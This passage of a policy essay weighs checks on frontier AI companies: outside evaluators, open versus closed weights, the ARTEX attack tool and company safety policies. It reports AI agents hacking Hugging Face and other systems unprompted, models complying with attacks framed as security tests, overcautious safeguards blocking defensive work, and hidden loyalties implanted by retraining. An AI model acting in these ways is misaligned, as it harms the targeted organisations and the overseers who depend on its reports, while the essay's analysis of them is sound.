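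The company would also publish a safety case, a document explaining why it believes it isn't endangering the public, and keep it up to date. Employees could criticise the safety case on social media without asking permission. Kokotajlo thinks all this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the models. He concedes that the same small group would still make the decisions, but they would have to make them in front of informed critics.

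### The price of letting people in

A large group of outside testers, like a large staff, is likely to leak something. If each of ten thousand researchers had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking, a company should expect about ten leaks. Kokotajlo's plan would limit the damage because the researchers could use the models but not download them, and the models' abilities would already be public. A determined group might still use its access for distillation or to plan an attack, so he wants heavy monitoring.

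Auditors with deeper access hold more dangerous secrets. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and researchers who work on unreleased models refer to them by codename (METR, 2026). Even so, attackers stole a key in 2026 that gave access to public models, and they later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. Spies who couldn't break into Anthropic or OpenAI might try METR instead, because it is a small non-profit that has seen inside both companies.

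Publishing details of a company's safeguards could also help outsiders or a misaligned AI get around them. Charnock and colleagues add that news of one company moving most of its computing to internal research might frighten its rivals into doing the same. Companies can avoid much of this risk by giving such details to regulators privately, but then the public has to trust the regulators.

Disclosure that helps rivals may do good as well as harm. If METR had published the reasons for Anthropic's speed-up, competitors might have copied its methods, and the danger that worries METR could have arrived sooner. But a smaller lead would also make Anthropic easier to restrain. Kokotajlo suspects that company leaders and officials exaggerate the harm of openness, since China is likely to learn much of this by spying anyway.

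### Who can act on a warning?

The main weakness, as Rosenbacke and colleagues describe it, is that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but can't stop anything. Embedded evaluators with permanent access wouldn't have to wait to be invited to each assessment. But the promise of permanent access doesn't give them the power to halt a training run, and a company that made it voluntarily could withdraw it.

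Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to start by recording, before each major decision, who is making it, who has objected, and whether anyone could still reverse it. Any company could do this alone. The public would see a summary, while an outside supervisor would see the full record, including the objectors' names, so that a junior employee could object without becoming a target. Contracts could later give the supervisor the power to stop a project, much as banking supervision started with an agreement among the banks, and legislation could make that power permanent.

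Officials can already use some of what evaluators find. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony in September about the Hugging Face break-in. Zvi supports a suggestion that Congress should subpoena Anthropic, and thinks lawmakers should read METR's full report. A committee could study the missing evidence in private, which would address McCandlish's objection about rivals. It wouldn't need an AI as good as Anthropic's to study that evidence.

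At present, a handful of outsiders can discover that a company is moving faster than it has told the public, and can embarrass it into saying more. They can do this only while the company gives them access and still needs employees who will talk to them. Their findings change the company's conduct only if investors, legislators or regulators act on them. Neither California's law nor New York's would have forced Anthropic to give METR access in August if it had refused. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would not need the company's permission.

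## Would wider distribution restore the checks, and at what cost?

METR could examine Anthropic's research only because Anthropic allowed it to. A critic with an AI as good as the company's would depend less on its goodwill. She could test the company's claims, look for faults in its products and prepare a case against it. This is the hope behind distribution, which means spreading access to AI, or control over it, among many people and institutions. But distribution can take at least five forms, and some restrain an AI company much more than others.

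### Five kinds of distribution

Suppose some tenants sue an AI company because software it sold to their landlord got them wrongly evicted. The company's lawyers use its best internal model. What the tenants can use depends on the kind of distribution:

- With paid access for all, they can open an account and use the company's own AI against it, on its servers and under its terms.
- With open weights, their lawyer can run a copy that the company can't switch off, though it will probably be some months behind the best model.
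- With several competing laboratories, they can hire AI from a rival that has no reason to protect the defendant.
- With a publicly funded research commons, a shared centre where independent scientists have their own chips and models, they can find an expert witness who doesn't depend on the industry.
- With the sale rule that Cotra proposes, the company has to offer them any model it uses internally, so they can have AI as good as its lawyers' if they can afford it.

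| Arrangement | Check it restores | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Paid access for all | Users, testers and reporters can examine the model on sale and complain about it | The company, or a government that gives it an order |
| Open weights | Researchers can study the model itself, and customers can stop paying its maker | Nobody can recall a released model, but its developer can keep the next one closed |
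| Several competing laboratories | Customers and governments can change supplier, and rivals can test each other's claims | No single company, though one could pull far ahead or buy the others |
| Publicly funded research commons | Courts and legislators can consult independent experts | Whoever pays for it or supplies its chips |
| Sale rule | Outsiders can use AI as good as the company's own | The legislature that made the rule, or a company that cheats without getting caught |

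### The case for spreading AI widely

Jeremy Howard, one of the critics of Fable's hidden limits, had made an early version of the case three years before in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), which objected to plans to license the development of advanced models. He argued that nobody can build a general-purpose tool, such as a computer or a pen, that people can't misuse, so a regulator who insists on safety will keep the public on a restricted service while the developer's staff keep the full model. The staff's advantage would then grow, because they could retrain the model, study its inner workings and use it to build the next one.

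In June 2026 Anthropic reserved the less restricted version of Fable 5 for approved organisations. This was roughly what Howard had feared, although no regulator had told Anthropic to do it.

Zuckerberg (2026) published *The AI Future Is for Everyone* in The Wall Street Journal on 28 July. It opens with the claim that the defining question is "who will have access" to superintelligence (quoted in *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*, Washington Examiner, 2026). He wants people to decide for themselves how to use it, instead of leaving the choice to experts or to the AI. In a longer essay that Meta published two weeks later, he imagines that one person has a superintelligent hacker and can break into almost any system. If everyone had one, he argues, the owners of those systems would use theirs to fix the weaknesses first.

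Zuckerberg adds that the police, the army and other defenders will have more computing power than criminals, so they can get more work out of the same model. That may well be true, but it means his balance of power relies partly on some institutions staying much stronger than everyone else.

Naam compares AI to the printing press rather than to nuclear weapons. In 1501, Pope Alexander VI warned that printing could spread serious evils, and concluded that full control of the presses was necessary. Naam thinks the Pope had reason to fear for the Church, but not for the world. Martin Luther soon used the presses to circulate his objections to the Church across Germany. Naam thinks powerful people tend to call a technology dangerous when it helps others challenge them. He wants many AI systems from different makers, so that people can use each one to check the others and don't all share the same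 blind spot.

Konwinski argues that medicine and aviation became safer because talented people could openly challenge what everyone assumed. He also thinks the internet could have been a closed system. The telephone and computing companies of the time had every reason to make it one, but researchers such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed it so that anyone could build on it without asking permission.

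### The open-weights letter

On 24 July 2026, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, asked Washington not to restrict open-weight models prematurely (text in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026). The companies argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparably good models. They also point out that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They admit that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace.

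According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, none of the letter's first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing, but News Anyway reports that OpenAI had signed by that evening, and Google joined the next day. OpenAI signed even though Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had reported two days before the letter that the two companies were similarly wary of open models. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) notes that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory to decline, even though OpenAI and Google also depend on closed models.

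Signing required very little of OpenAI and Google, because the letter calls for government restraint and doesn't commit anyone to release a model. Nvidia has more to gain, since anyone who runs an open model needs chips. Anthropic could lose a lot of business if its customers can download a substitute.

Dario Amodei gave different reasons in a post Anthropic published three days after the letter. He wrote that the company had never asked for a ban on open models, and that open models without dangerous abilities are a public good. He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competition but wouldn't stop criminals, because they are unlikely to be the legitimate businesses such a ban would cover. He agreed that open weights strengthen competition, at least for some uses, but thought wide access at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders.

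The Stimson Center argues that restrictions on access don't last long enough to be worth much. In June it cited an estimate by Nathan Lambert that open models were six to nine months behind, and inferred that anyone would be able to download the equivalent of Mythos within a year. It argues that the time would be better spent strengthening defences. Mythos can find flaws in software, for example, but the people who fix them already struggle to keep up with the reports they get. Meanwhile the Trump administration had proposed to cut $700 million from the budget of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps American organisations defend themselves.

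### Why access isn't control

OpenAI promises wide distribution. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) say they want to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI, an AI about as capable as a person at most work.

OpenAI keeps its leading models on its own servers, so a person's "personal AGI" would be an account with OpenAI. OpenAI would set the price, choose what the AI refuses to do, and decide when to replace the model. It could also close the account. If a billion people organised their lives around such accounts, they would all have better AI than they do now, but OpenAI would also have more power.

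A government can cut people off as well, as one did with Fable 5 in June. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that the British government then began to study how losing access to American models would affect the country's economy and security. Britain has set up a £500 million fund for its own AI. Konwinski puts the cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars, so the whole fund might not pay for one.

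Users and reporters can still test a hosted model and complain about it, but complaints have less influence when customers have no alternative.

Zuckerberg's company, Meta, also keeps some control. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, report that on the day of the essay Meta released the open model Muse Glimmer, which runs on a personal computer, and said it would offer developers access to a more powerful model, Muse Spark 1.2. Matt Lane, of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, agreed with Zuckerberg that open models are important, but warned that only Meta would benefit if everyone used AI that Meta had designed. A billion people using one company's assistants would not be a billion independent checks on that company.

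Open weights remove the danger that a provider will close a user's account, but they don't provide computing power. Amodei told his critics in August that open models only partly address the concentration of power, because people still need chips to train and run them. If each copy needs 64 chips, as with Kimi K3, a university with 640 chips could run ten copies and a company with a million could run more than 15,000, so the university could do far less work with the same model.

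Ten copies may be enough for some kinds of checking. A newspaper doesn't need 15,000 copies to go through a company's accounts, and a scientist can search a model for hidden loyalties with a few hundred chips if she has its weights. The shortage of chips matters much more when the work is a race, such as finding every flaw in a country's software or building the next model.

Improving a model is also harder than it was. In 2023 Howard thought a determined organisation could train its own frontier model for about $100 million, which hundreds of large companies could afford. He also suggested that volunteers could pool the chips in their gaming computers. At today's prices far fewer companies could compete, and most people who use open models rely on a few developers to keep releasing them. Moonshot AI can't take back Kimi K3, but it could keep its successor closed. An old model loses much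 of its value as a check when the leading models are improving quickly.

Zuckerberg writes that an AI which improves itself could learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity, and that whoever ran it could then outmatch everyone else combined with only a fraction of the world's chips. He argues that Meta and other laboratories should build enough computing capacity to keep up in the race for self-improving AI and still devote most of that capacity to people's own goals. Outsiders would need some way to verify how much went to those goals.

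### What a sale rule would have to say

Cotra's rule directly targets the gap between a company's internal and public models, so it would do more than ordinary paid access. But lawmakers would have to write it carefully, because a company could obey a simple version and still keep its advantage.

A company could technically offer its model to anyone but set an absurd price, such as $1 million per million tokens. It could also limit supply, serving customers with 100 chips while its staff used 100,000. Or it could claim to sell its best model while selling only a version like Fable 5, whose safeguards stop outsiders from using its full abilities to build frontier AI.

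A workable rule would therefore cover what a customer can do with the model, the price, and the amount available. An inspector would need to see which models the staff were using and for what. That requires much the same access METR had, with a legal right to it.

The timing of release also matters, because if a company could use a model for three months before selling it, the model might already have built its successor by the time outsiders could buy it. *Beware delaying public deployment* suggests releasing a model before the company uses it for its own research, which would remove that head start.

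If a model is too dangerous to sell, the rule also stops the company from using it. That protects the public from the company as well as from criminals. But then nobody can use the model to fix software, and a foreign rival that isn't subject to the rule may keep using its own dangerous models. A company could also keep using a dangerous model by claiming that it was safe to sell, so the rule would probably work only alongside independent tests.

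### What attackers did in autumn 2026

Critics of wide distribution used to rely mostly on forecasts of misuse. In the second half of 2026 they got some real evidence, much of it about a program called ARTEX. A developer using the name Autumn-27 released it free online in July for security teams to test their defences by attacking them.

The user connects ARTEX to a separate AI model, chooses a target and sets a goal. Different AI agents then plan the attack, carry it out and write up the results. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that some intruders went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. Even small groups can run several campaigns at once.

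The FBI found that attackers mostly connected ARTEX to Chinese models. They favored DeepSeek's Flash models, which are cheap, fairly capable, and showed no sign of refusing when the user described the attack as a security test.

Some of the harm was serious. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations. The attackers stole about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX. In early December, Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* described intrusions into an unclassified CIA system and an FBI database of warrants. Officials increasingly suspected that hackers linked to China had used ARTEX, but China denies this.

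ARTEX also shows how hard it is to withdraw a program after its release. Its developer removed it on 8 October because of the abuse. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* reported that a security company had found more than 130 variants by late November. Open model weights would spread in the same way.

This evidence against open weights is weaker than it first looks, because attackers also used closed models. One attacker, who stole data on about 67,000 customers of South Korean banks, combined ARTEX with agents from Anthropic's Claude Code. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that attackers used either cheap open models or AI access from illegal resellers, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents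 Automate Cyberattacks* describes an operation that Amazon discovered, in which thieves stole the keys to other people's AI accounts and used them to pay for the search for more keys. A company can at least cancel a stolen key once it notices the theft.

The attackers also didn't need the best AI. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, CISA said the new tools had changed the speed and scale of attacks, but not the methods hackers use or the weaknesses they look for. Keeping Mythos from the public would not have stopped criminals who used a cheap model to guess weak passwords. It may have prevented other attacks that would have needed Mythos, but nobody can count those.

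AI agents mainly change whom hackers target. Skilled hackers used to be scarce, so they focused on valuable targets. In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth of Nextron Systems explains that agents are cheap enough to examine everyone closely, including an organisation's forgotten websites and old code. He says an alarm can go off within seconds, but deciding to take an important system offline can still take an hour. He recommends leaving less to attack by removing every feature and connection that people don't need.

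Defenders have benefited from open models too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Fable 5. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*, Fable's safeguards couldn't identify the work as defensive. Hugging Face switched to GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and quickly contained the attack.

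### When attack is easier than defence

Defenders have some advantages in software. A program's owner has the source code, can search it for flaws with the same AI an attacker would use, and doesn't have to look for a flaw again once it is fixed. Naam thinks defence will win in the long run but expects break-ins to get worse first.

How much wider distribution helps attackers depends on how long flaws take to fix. Suppose an AI can find a flaw in a system in an hour, and the system's owner needs three weeks to repair it. If everyone gets the AI on the same day, attackers have almost three weeks to use the flaw. If the owner gets it a month earlier, the flaw can be repaired before attackers get the AI. But a month would not be enough for a power station that can replace its equipment only once a year.

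Biological attacks are probably harder to defend against. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone use widely available materials to turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He gives the example of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid vaccines. A month's head start wouldn't help much, because nobody could immunise eight billion people in that time.

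The number of people with access matters more when a single success can do enormous harm. If 100 million people can use a model and one in a million of them wants to cause a catastrophe, there are 100 attackers. If defences stop 99% of them, one still succeeds. The damage is limited if that attacker steals a company's customer database, but enormous if the attacker starts a pandemic. At the same rate, a group of 10,000 vetted scientists would have about a 1% chance of including even one attacker.

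Threats of punishment would work badly against thousands of anonymous people with access to superintelligence, some of whom want to die. Such threats have worked fairly well between a few nuclear powers, which know who their enemies are and have a great deal to lose.

Zuckerberg also treats biology as a special case. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, perhaps because it isn't profitable. He would control the physical materials, speed up approval of new treatments, and change his strategy if harmful examples began to appear. Waiting for harmful examples is reasonable for a model on Meta's servers but a poor plan for open weights, because by the time the first one appeared, anyone who wanted the model could have a copy.

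*Beware delaying public deployment* points out that a model can refuse to help with dangerous biology without hindering many defenders, whereas people who protect computers need the same skills as people who attack them. A company could therefore sell access to a model widely and still withhold most of the dangerous help with biology. If the model could be downloaded, however, anyone who had it could try to remove the refusals.

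### Does delay help?

The post's author thinks a delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, when a model is one of the first that could help cause a catastrophe. The effect is less clear over the following one to five years, because people learn what can go wrong by using each new model, and more defenders can prepare. Later still, the worst dangers may come from technologies that superintelligence invents. Society's ability to cope with them will depend on how well it has handled AI in general, and the author suspects that delay makes society handle AI worse.

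The author also considers a stricter approach, in which companies only ever release models much weaker than their best ones, to give defenders as large an advantage as possible. This might be the best way to prevent misuse, but it would cost the companies a lot of money, and they would have to keep it up for years. If one of them stopped, the public would suddenly get a much better model with no time to adapt.

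All of this concerns misuse by the public. A company's owners can also misuse AI, and the post concludes that delay looks bad once their misuse is considered.

Wide release also helps other developers catch up, and some of them may be more dangerous than the leader. Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, perhaps in secret and only for its army and police. If widely released American models helped it do so, their release would strengthen a worse concentration of power than the one it weakened.

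Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a charity that wants to pause advanced AI, doubts that Meta or anyone else could control an AI so much more capable than people. If he is right, wide distribution would put an uncontrollable technology in more hands. Zuckerberg replies in effect that billions of people won't adopt AI assistants they don't trust, so wide adoption would show that the problem had been solved. But people often trust products that don't deserve it, and an AI with a secret loyalty would try hard to seem trustworthy.

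### Defenders first

One compromise is to release a model in stages. Anthropic did this with Project Glasswing, and even the Stimson Center grants that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. Zuckerberg wants laboratories to give the government early versions of a model during training, so that officials could start repairing important systems without delaying the public release.

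Deciding who counts as a defender is difficult. Anthropic chose the roughly 200 organisations that Glasswing reached. The FBI warns that ARTEX is especially good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services that nobody maintains. Many of these belong to organisations that would never appear on a list of important partners. These organisations need to get cheap tools that work automatically before attackers do.

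A staged release also needs an end date. Without one, the chosen defenders get a lasting advantage over everyone else, and the developer keeps the power to choose them. A fixed period, perhaps with a short extension that a public authority could grant, would leave less to the developer's judgement.

### Between secrecy and open release

In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, published in June, the Berkeley researchers Asawa and Gonzalez think the argument has become needlessly polarised. They describe one camp that would restrict advanced AI to a few laboratories and another that dismisses safety concerns as an excuse for doing so. They take the dangers of both unsafe AI and concentrated power seriously, and reject the choice between them.

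Open weights alone don't solve the problem, in their view. An open model as good as the best closed ones would be unsafe, because nobody knows how to enforce safeguards once people have downloaded it. A much weaker open model would be safe enough, but it would leave the leading companies as powerful as before. This is a good objection to relying on open weights alone, but it is less convincing against open models a few months behind the best closed ones, which have already pushed down prices and helped Hugging Face.

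Asawa and Gonzalez want new non-profit institutions that do advanced research and represent the public. Trusted researchers would get secure access to a model's inner workings as well as its answers. The laboratories couldn't choose these researchers or cut them off for an unwelcome finding. The institutions would also train people to advise legislators, who now get most of their technical information from the companies they are supposed to regulate.

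The essay compares this with how societies handle medicines and nuclear weapons. Drug companies develop medicines, but regulators and outside scientists help decide whether they work. Governments kept nuclear weapon designs secret, but enough independent scientists understood the physics to warn people about the weapons and argue with official policy. With AI, fewer and fewer people outside the companies understand how the best systems work.

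Konwinski, who commented on drafts of the essay, has a similar plan for a research commons. It would need a lot of computing power, access to the best models, and money from governments and philanthropists. He doesn't want "openness at all costs", and he admits the commons couldn't match the largest laboratories' budgets. He hopes having less money would push its researchers towards ideas the laboratories overlook.

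A commons that always lags behind the leading AI companies won't restrain them through competition. It could still make other checks work better by helping people outside those companies develop expertise. For example, a judge who has to decide whether an AI company is telling the truth needs a few people who understand the evidence and aren't hoping to work for the company.

Keeping such an institution independent would be difficult. Asawa and Gonzalez acknowledge that some of today's laboratories began with similar aims, then turned to investors because the research cost so much. They suggest permanent support from governments, philanthropists and industry. But a commons that relies on Google's chips or a president's budget could lose that support if it criticised Google or the president.

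Amodei's compromise is to require all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to pass safety tests before release. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, calls this a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He expects long delays that would help China, and suspects Anthropic of wanting rules that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Amodei replies that Anthropic favours exempting them. Kahn adds that San Francisco has strict food safety rules and still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

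Tests of this kind would answer many questions about open weights better than a general argument could. They should also cover models that companies use only internally.

### Which facts would decide it

Some of the disagreement is about values, since people differ on whether they fear criminals or powerful institutions more. But a good deal of it is about facts that somebody could establish:

- **The time it takes to repair software.** If most organisations can fix a serious flaw within weeks, a short head start for defenders is enough. If hospitals and water companies need years, every widely available improvement in hacking will hurt them.
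- **How much AI helps an amateur to make a biological weapon.** If laboratory trials show that the hard part is still getting the materials and handling them, controls on materials may be enough. If a model removes most of the difficulty, its developer shouldn't release the weights.
- **Whether safeguards can survive a download.** Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training models in modules, which might make open ones safer. If it works, developers could give away most of a model's abilities and keep back the most dangerous.
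- **How much a copy is worth without the chips.** If a few hundred chips are enough to catch a company's lies and contest its claims in court, open weights are a real check. If the side with more chips nearly always wins, copies won't restrain the leader much, and a sale rule would have to guarantee customers a share of the computing.

Naam says he would change his mind about spreading AI if he believed a single model could by itself pose a material risk of extinction. Researchers can look for signs of such a risk before a release. A government that waits for their results can still allow the release later, but if it allows the release first and the model proves dangerous, it can't get the weights back.

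## Can the people in charge be trusted to bind themselves?

The company that built a dangerous model keeps it while researchers test it. Some people see little wrong with that if the company is careful. They reason that external checks protect us from bad leaders, so losing a few checks matters less if a good leader reaches superintelligence first.

### The case for a careful leader

This reply assumes that someone will build superintelligence, because nobody has persuaded every developer to stop. If the most cautious company drops out, a less cautious one takes its place. Anthropic used this reasoning when it rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February. It warned that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

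A careful company with a long lead could also do things that a close race rules out. It could spend six months looking for faults in its model, then license the model to competitors or hand control of it to an international body. Anthropic has promised something like the first step. It would delay development and release until it had a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe was contained. The promise applies if Anthropic has built, or is about to build, a model that dramatically speeds up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

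The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In November the company said it had met its threshold for AI-driven research, but OpenAI's best public model was about level with its own, so the promise probably didn't apply. If Anthropic pulls far ahead, it will decide for itself whether the conditions are met, and customers and rivals will have less power to object than they have now.

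The reply gives a good reason to prefer a careful leader to a careless one, but it doesn't show that the careful leader needs no checks. It also depends on who comes next, because companies outlast their chief executives. To use an invented figure, if each chief executive has a 10% chance of abusing the power, the chance that at least one of five does so is about 41%.

### The One Ring

In J.R.R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, the One Ring gives its owner power over everyone else and corrupts even people who want to use it for good. Some critics of centralised AI compare the Ring to an AI project so far ahead that it could dominate the world. The novel isn't evidence about AI companies, but these critics also explain in ordinary terms how power corrupts.

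Most people behave fairly well partly because they live among others who have about as much power as they do. A shopkeeper who cheats her customers loses them, and a manager who bullies his colleagues may not get their help when he needs it. Nobody knows how to make one person reliably good, so societies mostly rely on people to keep one another in line. Someone who no longer needs anyone else escapes that pressure.

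Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5 give this psychological claim some support. The company thought it had good reasons for the limits, and changed its mind a day after outsiders protested. Outside pressure improved a decision by people who probably meant well. But we can't infer from this episode what the same people would do with a superintelligence and no critics they needed to listen to.

The critics also argue that powerful people hear less bad news, because others are afraid to bring it to someone who can ruin them. The dictators Gunitsky describes, who promote loyal mediocrities, fit this pattern. The evidence from AI companies is weaker. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. In that case, staff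 did speak up, and the executives ignored them while OpenAI still had close rivals, so leaders can evidently disregard warnings without having overwhelming power.

An obedient AI might give a leader franker advice than frightened employees would. But the leader also decides how to train it, and could end up with a very intelligent AI that flatters them.

The argument about selection doesn't assume that anyone changes. An institution that seems likely to gain enormous power will attract people who want it, and they will fight hardest for the top jobs. A careful founder could therefore build a careful company and still lose control of it to one of these people.

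Hereditary monarchs give a rough way to separate the two effects, since they got power by birth rather than by seeking it. Many of them ruled cruelly, so selection can't be the only cause of cruelty in rulers. The comparison is imperfect because heirs to a throne have a strange upbringing.

Some people do give up power. George Washington resigned command of his army after the American Revolution and later left the presidency after two terms. But other leaders could have resisted if he had tried to stay, while a company that controlled a superintelligence might face nobody able to resist it. Perhaps some people would remain kind with absolute power for decades, but they are hard to identify beforehand, and a mistake could be permanent.

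A separate moral objection applies even if the leader never does anything wrong. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone else can interfere with them at will, even if that person chooses not to, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. People who care only about results won't find this persuasive, but anyone who shares Pettit's view of freedom has a reason to reject a company that nobody could stop, even a benevolent one.

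All these arguments are strongest against a single project far ahead of every other developer. Two or three companies of similar strength still have to deal with one another, which keeps some outside pressure on each unless they collude. The arguments therefore apply less to Anthropic and OpenAI at the end of 2026.

### A chief executive's warning about AI companies

Dario Amodei partly agrees with the critics. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he ranked the groups he feared might use AI to seize power. He put the Chinese Communist Party first, then democracies that are competitive in AI, then undemocratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies. He admitted it was "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to say so.

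His reasons are that AI companies control large data centres, know best how to use their models, and in some cases have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people. A company could, for example, use its products to brainwash those users. It mainly lacks the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so many steps towards an AI-run autocracy would be illegal or look very suspicious. That protects people only while the state is independent of the company and can see what the company is doing.

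Amodei thinks ordinary corporate governance is unlikely to be enough, because it exists to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud. Shareholders might profit greatly from a company that was taking over the economy. He suggests that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, not to let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability, and not to use their AI to spread propaganda in their favor.

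These promises are sensible and much more specific than a promise to be responsible. An inspector with the right records could check how much computing each executive used. But a promise restrains a chief executive only if someone else can make him keep it. Companies have tried or proposed putting limits on themselves in their models, in their own rules and in agreements with rivals.

### Models that obey the law

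Cotra proposes training models to obey the law rather than the company, which would build the limit into the AI itself. If a chief executive told the company's AI agents to break into a rival's email and delete records that a regulator had asked for, agents that obey the company would do both, but agents that obey the law would refuse, as some employees would. The executive would then have to find people willing to do it or give up.

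A law-abiding AI would restore some of the protection that disappears when AI replaces employees. It would protect most against the abuses that courts care about, such as fraud, hacking and violence. But a company can become extremely powerful without breaking the law, and a law-abiding AI would help it do so. The company could outbid its competitors, hire every good lobbyist and use its secret model to find gaps in the tax code.

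Some orders would also be legally uncertain, because legislators hadn't anticipated them. The AI would have to guess what a court would decide, or wait for a ruling. And the company's leaders might get the law changed if they had allies in government.

Retraining is a bigger problem. An executive who wants a thousand employees to break the law has to persuade or replace them one at a time, but he needs to retrain a model only once to get a thousand copies that will do it. He may not even need to do that if the company already keeps a "helpful-only" version, one trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful requests.

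Cotra therefore wants controls that would make secret retraining difficult, even for the chief executive. One such control is to require several people to approve any access to a model's weights. In 2024, Anthropic described plans for this, mainly as a defence against theft and rogue insiders, on the page where it logs changes to its policy (Anthropic, 2026). Its February policy goes further, with plans to record all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by staff and for training that departs from Claude's constitution.

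These measures would probably catch a rogue engineer, but they would do less against an executive who could dismiss the people reading the records. Anthropic recognises the problem and recommends that developers of the most capable models use controls that restrict everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". But this is one of its industry-wide recommendations, which it says it can't commit to following on its own.

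Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. That may be right, but it is the company's judgement of its own staff and leaders. Testing the finished model wouldn't settle this, because a hidden loyalty might not show up in tests. An outside inspector would have to watch the training, confirm that the company was using the same model, and look for other copies.

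### A policy that the company can rewrite

Anthropic published the first version of its safety policy in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar policies. Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to keeping the risks from its own models acceptably low, whatever other developers did. The February version replaced this commitment with both plans that Anthropic expects to carry out by itself and more ambitious recommendations for the industry. It also introduced public safety goals, which Anthropic calls "not hard commitments", and regular reports on the risks of its models.

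Anthropic's reason was that pausing while others continued could leave the world less safe, which is also the reasoning behind the case for a careful leader. That may be correct, but a limit that a company drops when competitors ignore it doesn't restrain the company much in a race.

*responsible scaling policy v3*, a post defending the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Its author accepts that many people had the impression that Anthropic was tying itself to the mast. In Greek myth, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Unlike Odysseus, whose crew refuse to untie him when he begs, Anthropic kept the power to release itself from its commitments.

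Outsiders disagree about how much harm the revision did. GovAI thinks it's better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave commitments in place that it won't follow, but worries that others will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also gives the company credit for announcing the change in advance. But he thinks the company broke promises that people had relied on, which makes it harder for laboratories and governments to trust one another's promises. Both are probably right. Announcing the change was better than hiding it, but the change still shows that the promise depended on the company's willingness to keep it.

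Anthropic's chief executive and the executive responsible for the policy can propose changes to it, but the board has to approve them. Before doing so, the board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that Anthropic set up to help keep the company to its public mission. The trust can advise against a change, but the policy gives it no veto.

Later revisions strengthened some checks and weakened others. In April, Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. But the February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* promised complete risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. The July version promises them to at least 200 employees and lightly redacted ones to the rest, so fewer people can now notice what the company has left out.

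Anthropic's chief executive and the executive responsible for the policy normally decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. But if the company justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other companies' AI is already dangerous, the board and the trust must both approve the report. This exception is useful because that is the excuse a company in a race is most likely to use, and someone besides the chief executive can veto it. The board could still remove the exception by changing the policy.

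Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword to the company's *2026 Public Benefit Report* that Anthropic has made significant progress towards its mission, but that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". The company's safety policy shouldn't be taken on faith either.

### Promises that rivals make together

If competition makes a company abandon its promises, the obvious remedy is for its competitors to make the same ones. Amodei (2026) proposed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He wanted to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

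His plan has three steps:

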